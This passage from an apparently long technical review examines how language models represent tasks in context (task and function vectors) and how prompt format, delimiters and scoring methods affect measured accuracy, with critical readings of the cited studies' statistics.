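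They also inserted a task vector that conflicted with the demonstrations still in the prompt. When the demonstrations showed the task of picking the last item of a list, accuracy was 95 per cent. After they inserted the vector for picking the first item, the model gave the first item in 78 per cent of cases. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the output mostly matched the vector's task.

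According to a footnote, the arrow in step 3 could be any token because the patch overwrites its state. The arrow matters only in the first run, where the task vector forms, and other markers can also be used there. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) applied the method at the last "=" of prompts with 60 examples.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the final position. Their prompts had ten demonstrations in a "Q:" and "A:" template, so the final token was the colon after "A". For each task, they averaged every head's output at that colon over 100 prompts. They then shuffled the labels in other prompts, which makes the task hard to infer, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The effect of head *a* is the increase in the probability of the right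 answer *y*:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here *p̃* is the prompt with shuffled labels and *ā_t* the head's average output for task *t*. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over tasks and selected the 10 strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

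$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}_t$$

They added the vector to the final token's state about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer with ten intact demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
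| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The selected heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which correspond to label words in these prompts. They could therefore carry out the second stage that Wang and colleagues hypothesize, in which information moves from the label words to the last colon.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted vectors at other tokens too, but effective task vectors and function vectors tended to form only at key colons, such as the last one in the prompt. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' results, because a newline or a field name can hold useful information about one example without holding the whole task. In Gemma 3 models, attempts to get function vectors to work without demonstrations failed.

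### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Function vectors work poorly for some tasks. In GPT-J, the vector for classifying film reviews, a task close to the running example, had little effect on prompts without demonstrations.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) compared a task that draws on the model's knowledge with a categorisation task. Patching the final token's state let the model perform the knowledge task without demonstrations, but accuracy on the categorisation task stayed near the chance level of 50 per cent. Gao and Gao's account could explain the difference. If the label words store which label goes with each class, removing the demonstrations also removes that information.

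According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector is a weighted combination of the demonstrations and acts like a single representative demonstration. On this view, it would be poor at conveying two arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", because a single demonstration can show only one of them. Bai and colleagues also cite *One Task Vector is not Enough* by Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), which found that complex tasks often need several vectors.

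### Moving a vector to another template

If a task vector represents only the task, a vector from one template should work in another. Todd and colleagues took function vectors from GPT-J prompts labelled "Q:" and "A:" and tested them in 20 templates with different field names and delimiters. Adding the vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent. They describe this as similar to the result in the original template, but it is 17.5 points lower, and results varied much more between templates. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. When given "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's antonym in 67.7 per cent of cases with the vector and 0.3 per cent without it.

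Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a larger test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each of 12 tasks had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For one template, Nadaf took the average final-token state with demonstrations, subtracted the average without them, and added the difference while the model processed another template. Pairing each template with the other seven gave 56 transfers per task, or 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models.

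Most vectors transferred well to other templates. In the base Llama model, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8 per cent in the original template and 74.4 per cent in the others. Accuracy fell most on translation from English to Spanish, from 83.3 to 65.6 per cent. Vectors transferred no better between templates of similar style, such as two questions, than between a question and a formula.

These figures probably overstate how portable the vectors are. Every template contained a word that names the task, so the new prompt supplied some of the information the vector was supposed to carry. Nadaf also reported the best result over all layers and strengths. Todd and colleagues' templates included neutral ones such as "x:" and "y:", which may partly explain why accuracy fell further in their test.

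A vector that works in several formats can still contain information about the format it came from. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors grouped more by input format than by concept, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format. "Concept vectors", built from a different set of attention heads, grouped by concept across formats. Nadaf's results suggest that such differences in direction have little effect on transfer. After accounting for the task, the similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

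Format may matter more when the task vector forms. In the running example, replacing the final "Sentiment:" with an arrow changes which token the task representation forms at. Replacing newlines with bars leaves the last colon in place but changes which tokens it draws information from. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a large effect of this kind in models trained on synthetic tasks. When the output directly followed the input, the researchers could extract a task vector that performed better than chance. With an arrow between input and output, all four extraction methods gave nearly random results.

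Nadaf's results in pretrained models point the same way. Vectors that worked well in their own template usually worked well in others (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), and the poor transfers from English to Spanish came mainly from a few templates that produced weak vectors. Task difficulty may explain part of this correlation, since the task alone explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in transfer accuracy. To support the idea that reformatting works by rerouting information, the results would also need to show that templates with weak vectors have low accuracy with ordinary demonstrations, and they do not show this.

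## How far accuracy moves when only the format changes

Measuring the effect of format alone first requires deciding which formats count as the same prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* with a grammar, a small set of rules for building formats. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a field name such as "Review", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. Other rules join fields with a delimiter or arrange them as a numbered list.

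Two formats are equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same field names. They may differ in separators, delimiters, numbering style and the capitalisation of field names. The first demonstration in the running example could therefore read "REVIEW - The plot is slow and dull. || SENTIMENT - Negative". Replacing "Review" with "Comment" would break the equivalence, because a new word could change the meaning. Further restrictions exclude layouts that people rarely write, such as a line break after each field name when the fields share a line.

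### Searching for the best and worst formats

If *m(p_i, D)* is a model's accuracy on dataset *D* with format *p_i*, the format spread is

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model runs for a single task. Sclar and colleagues devised FormatSpread, which needs fewer runs. It treats the search as a bandit problem, a term that comes from a gambler trying to find the best of many slot machines by playing them.

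1. For each format, the method keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. The distributions all start near the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. It draws a random value from each distribution and tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of questions.
3. It updates that format's distribution with the results and draws again.
4. After half the budget, it searches for the worst format in the same way, using the results it already has.

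The first search soon drops weak formats and uses most of its runs on the strongest candidates. With 51,200 runs for 320 formats, its estimate came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, compared with within 4 points when the runs were divided equally among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues varied the prompt format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the demonstrations, their order and the line breaks between them the same. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76 points, from LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a maximum of 87.6, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.2. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

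The results were of little use for choosing a format. When one format was more accurate than another in LLaMA-2-7B, it was also more accurate in LLaMA-2-13B only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers also made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and measured accuracy before the changes and after each one. Accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order.

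The separator after the field name affected accuracy more consistently than the delimiter between fields. In LLaMA-2-7B, at least two separators gave clearly different ranges of accuracy on 22 per cent of tasks, compared with 1 per cent for delimiters. A delimiter could still affect accuracy a great deal in combination with other formatting choices.

### Thirty characters between demonstrations

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only what Sclar and colleagues had kept constant, the boundary between demonstrations. They tried 30 characters there, 29 punctuation marks and symbols plus the newline. With "#", the running example would become:

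```
Review: The plot is slow and dull.
Sentiment: Negative#Review: A warm, funny film.
Sentiment: Positive#Review: I loved every minute.
Sentiment:
```

They tested the instruction-tuned versions of four open models on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They put the demonstrations and the question in a single user message. They also tested GPT-4o, but only on MMLU. Scores below are in per cent and spreads are in percentage points.

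| Model | Best MMLU score | Worst MMLU score | MMLU mean ± standard deviation | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 ("&") | 39.8 ± 3.7 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 ("!") | 41.5 ("#") | 49.7 ± 5.7 | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 ("!") | 30.8 ("?") | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 ("!") | 64.2 (")") | 73.7 ± 4.1 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
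| GPT-4o | 78.6 ("@") | 33.0 ("?") | 69.3 ± 8.8 | 45.6 | – | – |

The spread given for Qwen is slightly too low. It should be 25.0 points, because "$" scores 40.05 per cent in the full results, which is below the stated minimum.

The paper's abstract says that MMLU performance can vary by "±23%", but 23 points is roughly the full range from worst to best, not the variation on each side of the average. The abstract also leaves out the small effects on ARC-Challenge. Across the same 30 characters, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varied by more than 20 points on MMLU but by 1.8 on ARC-Challenge, where Llama-3.1-70B's varied by only 2.6. The spread on one test is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive a model is in general.

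Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are as brittle as smaller ones. The evidence is mixed, since Llama-3.1-70B had a larger spread than the 8B model on CommonsenseQA but a smaller one on the other two tests.

They also claim that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. In their full MMLU results for the three smaller models, this is true only if different models get different characters. When all three share a character, Qwen2.5-7B comes first with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five. The choice of a shared delimiter can therefore still change the winner, but it never puts Llama-3.1-8B first.

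The effect can be larger when the model cannot answer without the demonstrations. Su and colleagues used Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, and replaced the category names with labels such as "class_00". Llama-3.1-8B scored about 20 or 80 per cent, depending on whether a space or a newline separated the demonstrations. On a dictionary lookup task, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. On MMLU, by contrast, the model can draw on its own knowledge, and the demonstrations mostly show it how to answer.

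### What a range hides

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so adding a format can increase it but never reduce it. Suppose the accuracies of many formats follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected spread would be about 12 points for 10 random formats, 16 for 30 and 24 for 500, even though the model is equally sensitive to format in each case. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17 per cent of their tasks. Comparing spreads from studies with different numbers of formats is therefore misleading unless the standard deviations are also available.

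One or two outlying formats can also account for much of a spread. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.99 per cent on MMLU with the newline, 3.3 standard deviations above its mean of 39.83. Excluding the newline reduces the spread from 18.3 to 14.3 points, and excluding "!" as well reduces it to 10.0. The newline is an ordinary choice, and most of the unusual characters gave similar, much lower scores.

GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. It scored 32.97 per cent with "?", which was 4.1 standard deviations below its mean, and its next lowest score was 48.89 per cent with a colon. Without these two characters, the spread falls from 45.6 to 17.6 points. More than half of the characters gave scores between 68.3 and 73.4 per cent. The newline was slightly below average at 67.1 per cent. GPT-4o's third-lowest score was with "!", the best choice on MMLU for three of the open models.

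Gemma-2-9B is the most extreme case. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7 per cent with a newline and between 59.2 and 61.8 per cent with every other character. On CommonsenseQA, excluding "?" reduces its spread from 16.4 to 2.4 points, so a user would mainly have to avoid the question mark. Llama-3.1-70B had no such outlier on CommonsenseQA. Its spread is still 35.7 points without its best and worst characters, so a user could lose many points with any of several reasonable choices.

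The standard deviation uses every score, while the spread uses only the highest and lowest, although outliers still affect both. On MMLU, the standard deviation was about 4 to 6 points for the four open models, which is enough to matter when comparing models that score within a few points of each other. Sclar and colleagues found a similar median standard deviation of about 4 points for LLaMA-2-7B on 30 tasks, with 500 formats per task. A full list of scores, or at least the mean, the standard deviation and the score with the usual format, would be much more informative than the spread.

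### A test that found no significant effect

Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *PROMPTPRISM* that changing the delimiter between the main parts of a prompt, such as the instruction, the demonstrations and the question, made no statistically significant difference to the score. The task was to write a short piece of text, and the score measured how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer.

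| Delimiter between parts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Two newlines | 56.5 | 47.2 |
| A line with "####" | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| One newline | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Tab | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Other white space | 54.5 | 39.8 |

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fairly reassuring, with 5.7 points between the best and worst delimiters. But Llama-3.2-3B lost 13.7 points when a tab replaced the two newlines. The experiment covered one task, with about 50 answers for each model and delimiter. A test with so few answers can easily miss a real effect, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that delimiters don't matter.

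Reordering the parts did make a significant difference in the same study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 13.5 with the question in the middle of the prompt and rose to 63.4 with the instruction at the end. The delimiter result doesn't directly contradict Su and colleagues, because putting a tab between an instruction and a block of examples is a different change from putting a "#" between one answer and the next question, and the two studies used different tasks.

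### When the scoring creates the spread

A low score can mean that the model chose the wrong answer, or that the scoring method missed the right one. Two automatic scoring methods are common. Probability scoring takes the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Text matching searches the model's written reply for a listed answer.

Text matching fails if the model answers correctly in an unexpected form. At the last colon of the running example, it might write "The reviewer loved it". A program that accepts only "Positive" or "Negative" at the start of the reply would mark this as wrong. For strict text matching,

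$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{valid answer}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{valid answer})$$

Suppose the model judges 90 per cent of reviews correctly and always gives a valid label, so it scores 90 per cent. If a new delimiter leads it to write full sentences instead of labels half the time, the score drops to 45 per cent, even though it judges the reviews just as well.

Probability scoring avoids this problem because it always produces a listed answer, but a slight preference for one word can decide the result. If the model is about to write a sentence rather than a label, it may give "Positive" a probability of 0.004 and "Negative" 0.006. The method then records "Negative", although the two labels together had only a 1 per cent chance of appearing and the model's actual reply might have been correct.

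Sclar and colleagues found a median accuracy spread of 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, when they scored answers by text matching, compared with 7.5 points overall when they scored by probability. Under text matching, accuracy correlated with the share of replies that matched any listed answer, at 0.64 to 0.76 in LLaMA-2-7B and 13B and 0.93 to 0.96 in the two Falcon models. A format that lowered the Falcon models' accuracy had therefore usually stopped them from giving any of the listed answers.

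The scoring method can reverse which format is better. When LLaMA-2-7B sorted passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after the two field names raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent under probability scoring but lowered it from 61.2 to 33.2 per cent under text matching. The 78-point gain therefore did not show that removing the colons helped the model understand the passages.

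GPT-4o's large spread may partly have a similar cause. Su and colleagues scored the open models by probability, but they could not obtain probabilities for GPT-4o, so they wrote a text filter. The filter accepts a letter from A to D only if a full stop, white space or the end of the reply follows it, allowing for an optional closing bracket. The three characters with the lowest scores were "?", ":" and "!". If GPT-4o copied the demonstrations' pattern and replied "B?", the filter would reject it even if B was correct. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not report how many replies the filter rejected. It also cannot be the whole explanation, since the filter would reject "B," and "B;" too, yet GPT-4o scored about average with commas and semicolons.

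#### Replacing the automatic score with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote 12 templates that differed in the wording of the instruction, the way they asked for an answer and the labels on the options. They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a second language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply.

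For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent with probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also state that the judged scores varied by 17 points, but this must be an error, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.

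The ranking of the models also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the conventional scoring method already recognised equivalent expressions. Replacing it with a judge changed almost nothing, so careful automatic scoring can be as stable as a judge.

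A judge that is too lenient could hide real differences, so Hua and colleagues asked people to mark 600 replies per benchmark. Their verdicts closely matched the judge's, but they were the same under all 12 templates for only 73 per cent of questions, and for 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The template changed whether the model was right on about a quarter of the questions, but gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. A stable average is enough for comparing models, but someone asking a particular question may still get a different answer if the wording changes.

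These results leave the question open for delimiters, because Hua and colleagues did not vary the character between demonstrations. But the two studies overlap in models and benchmarks, and comparing them raises doubts about Su and colleagues' scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.2 per cent on ARC-Challenge in Su and colleagues' tests and 82.6 per cent with the judge. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap, but the lower figure seems to underestimate the model's ability.

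Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary instruction data. It scored between 57.0 and 58.1 per cent on MMLU with each of the 30 characters, whereas the much larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 52.0 per cent at best. The training is unlikely to have given the small model more knowledge than the large one. It may have made the model's answers fit the test better, but the paper gives no scores from before the training, so it doesn't show how much they changed.

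Some scoring failures are still failures for the user. If a program can only process "Positive" or "Negative", a format that makes the model write a sentence will break it, even if the model understood the review. Separating scoring failures from wrong judgements matters most when explaining why accuracy varies between formats. A missing label could result from a change at the last colon alone, while a wrong judgement suggests that the model used the review or the demonstrations differently.

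None of these four studies tested a model released in 2026. The models in the two delimiter experiments, by Su and colleagues and Jeoung and colleagues, all date from 2024, so their spreads may not hold for current systems. A useful new test would give a current model the same 30 characters and score every reply both automatically and by hand. Any spread that remained in the human scores would be a real change in the answers.

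## Whether reformatting works by rerouting information

Delimiters and template tokens can store information, and changing them can change accuracy. It is tempting to combine these findings and conclude that a bad format lowers accuracy because it disturbs the route by which information reaches the final token. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Some delimiters, label words and template tokens carry information that later tokens use.
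2. Reformatting changes these tokens or their states.
3. Later tokens therefore receive different information.
4. This difference causes the change in accuracy.

Suppose a model answers the running example correctly when a newline follows each label word but incorrectly when "#" does. If rerouting explains the difference, the newline after "Negative" stores information that the last colon uses, such as information about the first review or the fact that an example has ended, and "#" stores it less well. But the model could also fail because it processes "Negative#Review" as a hashtag, in which case the information stored at the delimiter would have little effect on the error.

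### Formats leave a trace in the model's states

The first premise holds for some models and tasks but not others. For example, Pythia-2.8b used the sentiment stored at commas, but patching the newline hardly changed the rhymes Qwen3 models wrote in Ma and Rui's experiments. If a model does not use what its newlines store, a new delimiter cannot lower its accuracy by storing less. Evidence for the first premise therefore has to come from the same model and task where reformatting changed accuracy.

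The second premise is true of the tokens by definition. Sclar and colleagues tested whether it is also true of the model's states. For each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 questions through LLaMA-2-7B in 10 formats and saved the last layer's state at the end of the prompt. They then trained a classifier to identify the format from the directions in which these states varied most. With 100 of the 4,096 directions, the classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time on every task, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

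This is less surprising given that the classifier can often identify the format from the last token alone. The prompt ends with the separator that follows a field name, and the formats differ in that separator. The experiment also didn't examine the states at delimiters earlier in the prompt.

Sclar and colleagues then used only the two directions with the most variation and compared the classifier's accuracy with the format spread on each task. The correlation was 0.424, or 0.555 with five demonstrations. They describe accuracy and spread as "highly correlated", but a correlation of 0.424 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in spread. The correlation also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve rerouting. The last layer's state determines the next token, and this comparison used text matching to score the answers. A format that makes the model write a sentence instead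 of a label would both change that state and lower the score.

### The dictionary lookup experiment

Su and colleagues offer evidence for the third premise from the dictionary lookup task, on which Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0 and 95 per cent depending on the delimiter. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the model has to give the value for one of them. General knowledge doesn't help, so the model must find that key in the prompt.

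To find out why the delimiter matters so much, one study compared the newline with the space. For each prompt, it computed a score for the key the question asked about and the average score of the other keys. The newline raised the requested key's score by 25 per cent, with a t-statistic of 15.59. The study concludes that a good delimiter steers the model's attention towards the relevant part of the prompt.

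Su and colleagues computed these "attention scores", as the paper calls them, by feature ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the input and measures how much the output changes. They are not attention weights. Each score covers every route from the key to the answer and cannot distinguish between them. The last token may attend to the key directly, or it may get the information from a delimiter or a value that attended to the key earlier. Su and colleagues did not compute scores for the delimiters themselves.

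The direction of causation is also unclear. Suppose the score is the drop in the probability of the right answer when the key is missing. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 with the key and 0.1 without it, the score is 0.8. If a worse format lowers the probability with the key to 0.3, the score is at most 0.3, regardless of why the format is worse. A model that answers correctly must depend on the right key, so a higher score may show little more than that the model answers correctly.

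The large t-statistic makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure the size of the effect, because it also grows with the number of prompts. A value of 15.59 would mean an average difference of about 1.6 standard deviations with 100 prompts, but only 0.5 with 1,000. The comparison also covers only two delimiters and one model. Scores for all the delimiters would be more informative, because they would show whether the scores rise and fall with accuracy. The actual attention weights from the last token to the keys would also help.

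### Saliency across prompts

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, also looked for differences in what a model uses under different prompts. By sensitivity they mean something other than format spread. They kept the prompt's wording fixed, altered words in the text that the model had to judge, and counted how often the answer changed:

$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

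Here *n* is the number of altered versions and *f_m* is how often the most common answer appears among the *n* + 1 predictions. If seven of ten predictions agree, the sensitivity is 0.3. Across six models, including GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5, prompts with lower sensitivity tended to give higher accuracy (correlation −0.88).

Lu and colleagues explain this with saliency, the size of the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each token. In GPT-JT-6B, the tokens of the surrounding prompt had much higher average saliency than the tokens of the text to be judged. On film reviews, for example, the average was 0.0126 for the prompt and 0.0031 for the text. Sensitivity was lower when this gap was larger (correlation −0.76). This makes sense if an answer that depends more on the rest of the prompt depends less on the words the researchers altered.

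But a third of the data came from a prompt that contained the answer, as in "The answer is 0". Changing the text has almost no effect on a model that can copy the answer, so sensitivity with this prompt was between 0 and 3 per cent. Without it, the correlation fell to −0.57 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.083). Of the two remaining prompts, one asks a plain question and the other attributes the text to a man called Bob and asks for his opinion.

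| Dataset | Saliency gap, plain | Saliency gap, Bob | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 8.6 | 7.7 | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 4.7 | 4.7 | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| MNLI (inference) | 9.7 | 5.0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| RTE (inference) | 7.5 | 5.8 | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 9.5 | 7.9 | 28.2% | 28.8% |

The plain prompt has the larger gap on every dataset, though only slightly on CSQA, so it should also have the lower sensitivity. It does so only on CSQA and SST2. On MNLI, the gap almost halves while sensitivity barely changes. The remaining correlation therefore comes mainly from differences between datasets, and is weak evidence about why one prompt works better than another. It is even weaker evidence about delimiters, because Lu and colleagues counted instructions, field names and punctuation together as prompt tokens.

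### A counting task that depends on the delimiter

Testing the fourth premise requires intervening inside the model, preferably on prompts that differ only in their delimiters. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) comes close to such a test. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times and asks how often it appears. Venkatesh tested instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

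The two larger Qwen models were right with both spaces and commas, and Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 with both. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are inconsistent, since commas correct its answer in the main table but no delimiter does in an appendix. Only Llama-3.2-3B clearly depended on the format. Venkatesh traced its wrong answer to the feed-forward network in layer 26 of 28. The last column below shows how much that network contributed to the difference between the wrong answer's score and the right answer's score (wrong minus right).

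| Between the words | Answer | Contribution of layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 14 | +1.75 |
| Comma | 10 | −4.13 |
| Newline | 10 | −2.13 |
| Bar | 10 | −3.13 |

The network therefore pushes the model towards 14 when the delimiters are spaces, and away from 14 with any of the other delimiters. Venkatesh also used the logit lens, which reads the model's intermediate states as if each were the final one. With spaces, the leading answer was 10 just before this network and 14 just after it.

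A linear probe could predict the number of words from the final position's state throughout the model, with an *R*² of 0.93 even in the last layer. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that the late network overwrites it. If so, the information reaches the final token despite the bad format, and the error arises later. This would count against a simple version of the rerouting account, in which the model answers wrongly because the information it needs never reaches the final token.

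However, the probe's training prompts differed only in the number of words, so longer prompts always had higher counts. The probe may have learned to detect prompt length, and the model may never have computed a count. Testing the probe on prompts with the same number of apples but different total lengths would distinguish sensitivity to length from sensitivity to count.

The ablation results also don't fully support the claim that this network is "causally decisive" in Llama-3.2-3B. When Venkatesh set the network's output to zero, the model still answered 14. Replacing the output with its average from prompts with ten different words changed the answer to 11. Both interventions moved the scores towards the correct answer, 10, so the network contributes to the error, but neither corrected it. The network's contribution also doesn't determine the answer by itself, because when Venkatesh rephrased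 the instruction as a "how many" question, the model answered 10 even though the network still favoured the wrong answer by 1.06.

Venkatesh places the trigger for the error earlier in the model but does not trace it. The trigger could lie in the states of the commas, in the states of the words next to them or in the attention pattern. Venkatesh rules out a collapse of attention by comparing a list of ten apples with a list of nine apples and a banana. Attention was spread over the list almost equally in both cases. But both prompts used spaces, and all five models answered the banana prompt wrongly. To explain the effect of the delimiter, Venkatesh would need to compare attention with spaces and with commas.

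The commas do not help with counting in general either. For a list of ten different words, Llama-3.2-3B output 11 whether the words were separated by spaces or commas. Llama-3.2-1B output the correct count with spaces but 14 with commas.

### Patching between prompts for the same task

Other researchers have compared a model's internals across prompts that differ in more than their delimiters. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with demonstrations such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They tested 13 models on 17 simple tasks, and their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on the antonym task could differ fourfold between prompts.

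They looked for attention heads whose output describes the task when translated into words with the logit lens. They call these lexical task heads. On antonyms, for instance, some produce "opposite" and "reverse". Instructions and demonstrations shared 73 per cent of these heads on average. This seems to conflict with *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which Yang and colleagues summarise as finding mostly separate heads for the two styles. But that paper studied function-vector heads, which researchers select by their effect on the answer, so the two methods may pick out different parts of the model.

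Yang and colleagues then averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts of one style and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. Once scaled up, the inserted outputs raised accuracy by a similar amount whether they came from instructions or demonstrations. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. Depending on the task, the heads recovered 10 to 90 per cent of performance.

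The next experiment comes closer to testing the fourth premise. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from successful prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into failing ones. This corrected some of the failures, and other heads then promoted the right answer more strongly. A weak task signal is therefore a plausible cause of some differences between prompts. The result is harder to interpret because of the scaling, which, if strong enough, might also correct a prompt that failed for another reason.

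Yang and colleagues also found failures in which the prompt activated a competing task. In one prompt, the demonstrations paired "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", and the question was "Bluesmobile". The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because the second demonstration could be about countries as well as producers. A poor delimiter might also activate a competing task if it made the prompt look like code or a hashtag, but they didn't test this. Their patches also don't show where the heads get the task information, so a weak signal could come from delimiters, label words or ordinary words.

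*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares the circuits, or sets of connected components, that models use to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper found several families of circuits in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, depending on the template. In GPT-2 Small, one head in layer 5 carried almost the same signals whichever name came first. In Gemma-2 2B, some heads were part of the circuits for two similar templates but carried nearly unrelated signals in each circuit.

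Changing the template can therefore change how a model does a task, which makes rerouting more plausible. But a model may be equally accurate with two different circuits, so a difference between circuits is not enough to explain a difference in accuracy.

### Rival explanations

A new delimiter can change how the tokenizer splits the text around it. Llama 3's tokenizer places a symbol such as "#" in the same chunk as the letters after it, so "#" can merge with the start of "Review", whereas a newline cannot. The model then receives different tokens for the word, and accuracy could change even if delimiters stored no information. Tokenization can't explain every case, though. LLaMA-2 gives many symbols their own token, yet Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in its accuracy across prompt formats. In the counting task, the list had ten tokens when spaces separated the words, so merged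 words did not cause the miscount.

Some formats may also work less well because they are rare in training data. Su and colleagues counted five delimiters in Tulu, a dataset used to fine-tune the Olmo 2 models. Newlines made up 67.5 per cent of the total, bars 16.0 per cent and semicolons 0.8 per cent. Yet on MMLU, semicolons did better than bars in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, and bars did better only in Llama-3.1-8B. The newline, the most common of the five, ranked 12th of 30 characters in Qwen2.5-7B. However, Tulu isn't the data these models were trained on, and a count of characters doesn't show how often they separate examples.

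*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports a more direct test of rarity. When a wrong number was inserted into arithmetic problems as a distractor, small Qwen and Llama models nearly always gave it as their answer. If they did this because an answer marker such as "####" was familiar, they should do it less often with markers designed to be absent from the training data. With "##FINAL##" and two other such markers, the Qwen model gave the wrong number 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for "####". The Llama model gave it 90.5 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for "####". Rarity made little difference here, but these markers introduce an answer instead of separating examples.

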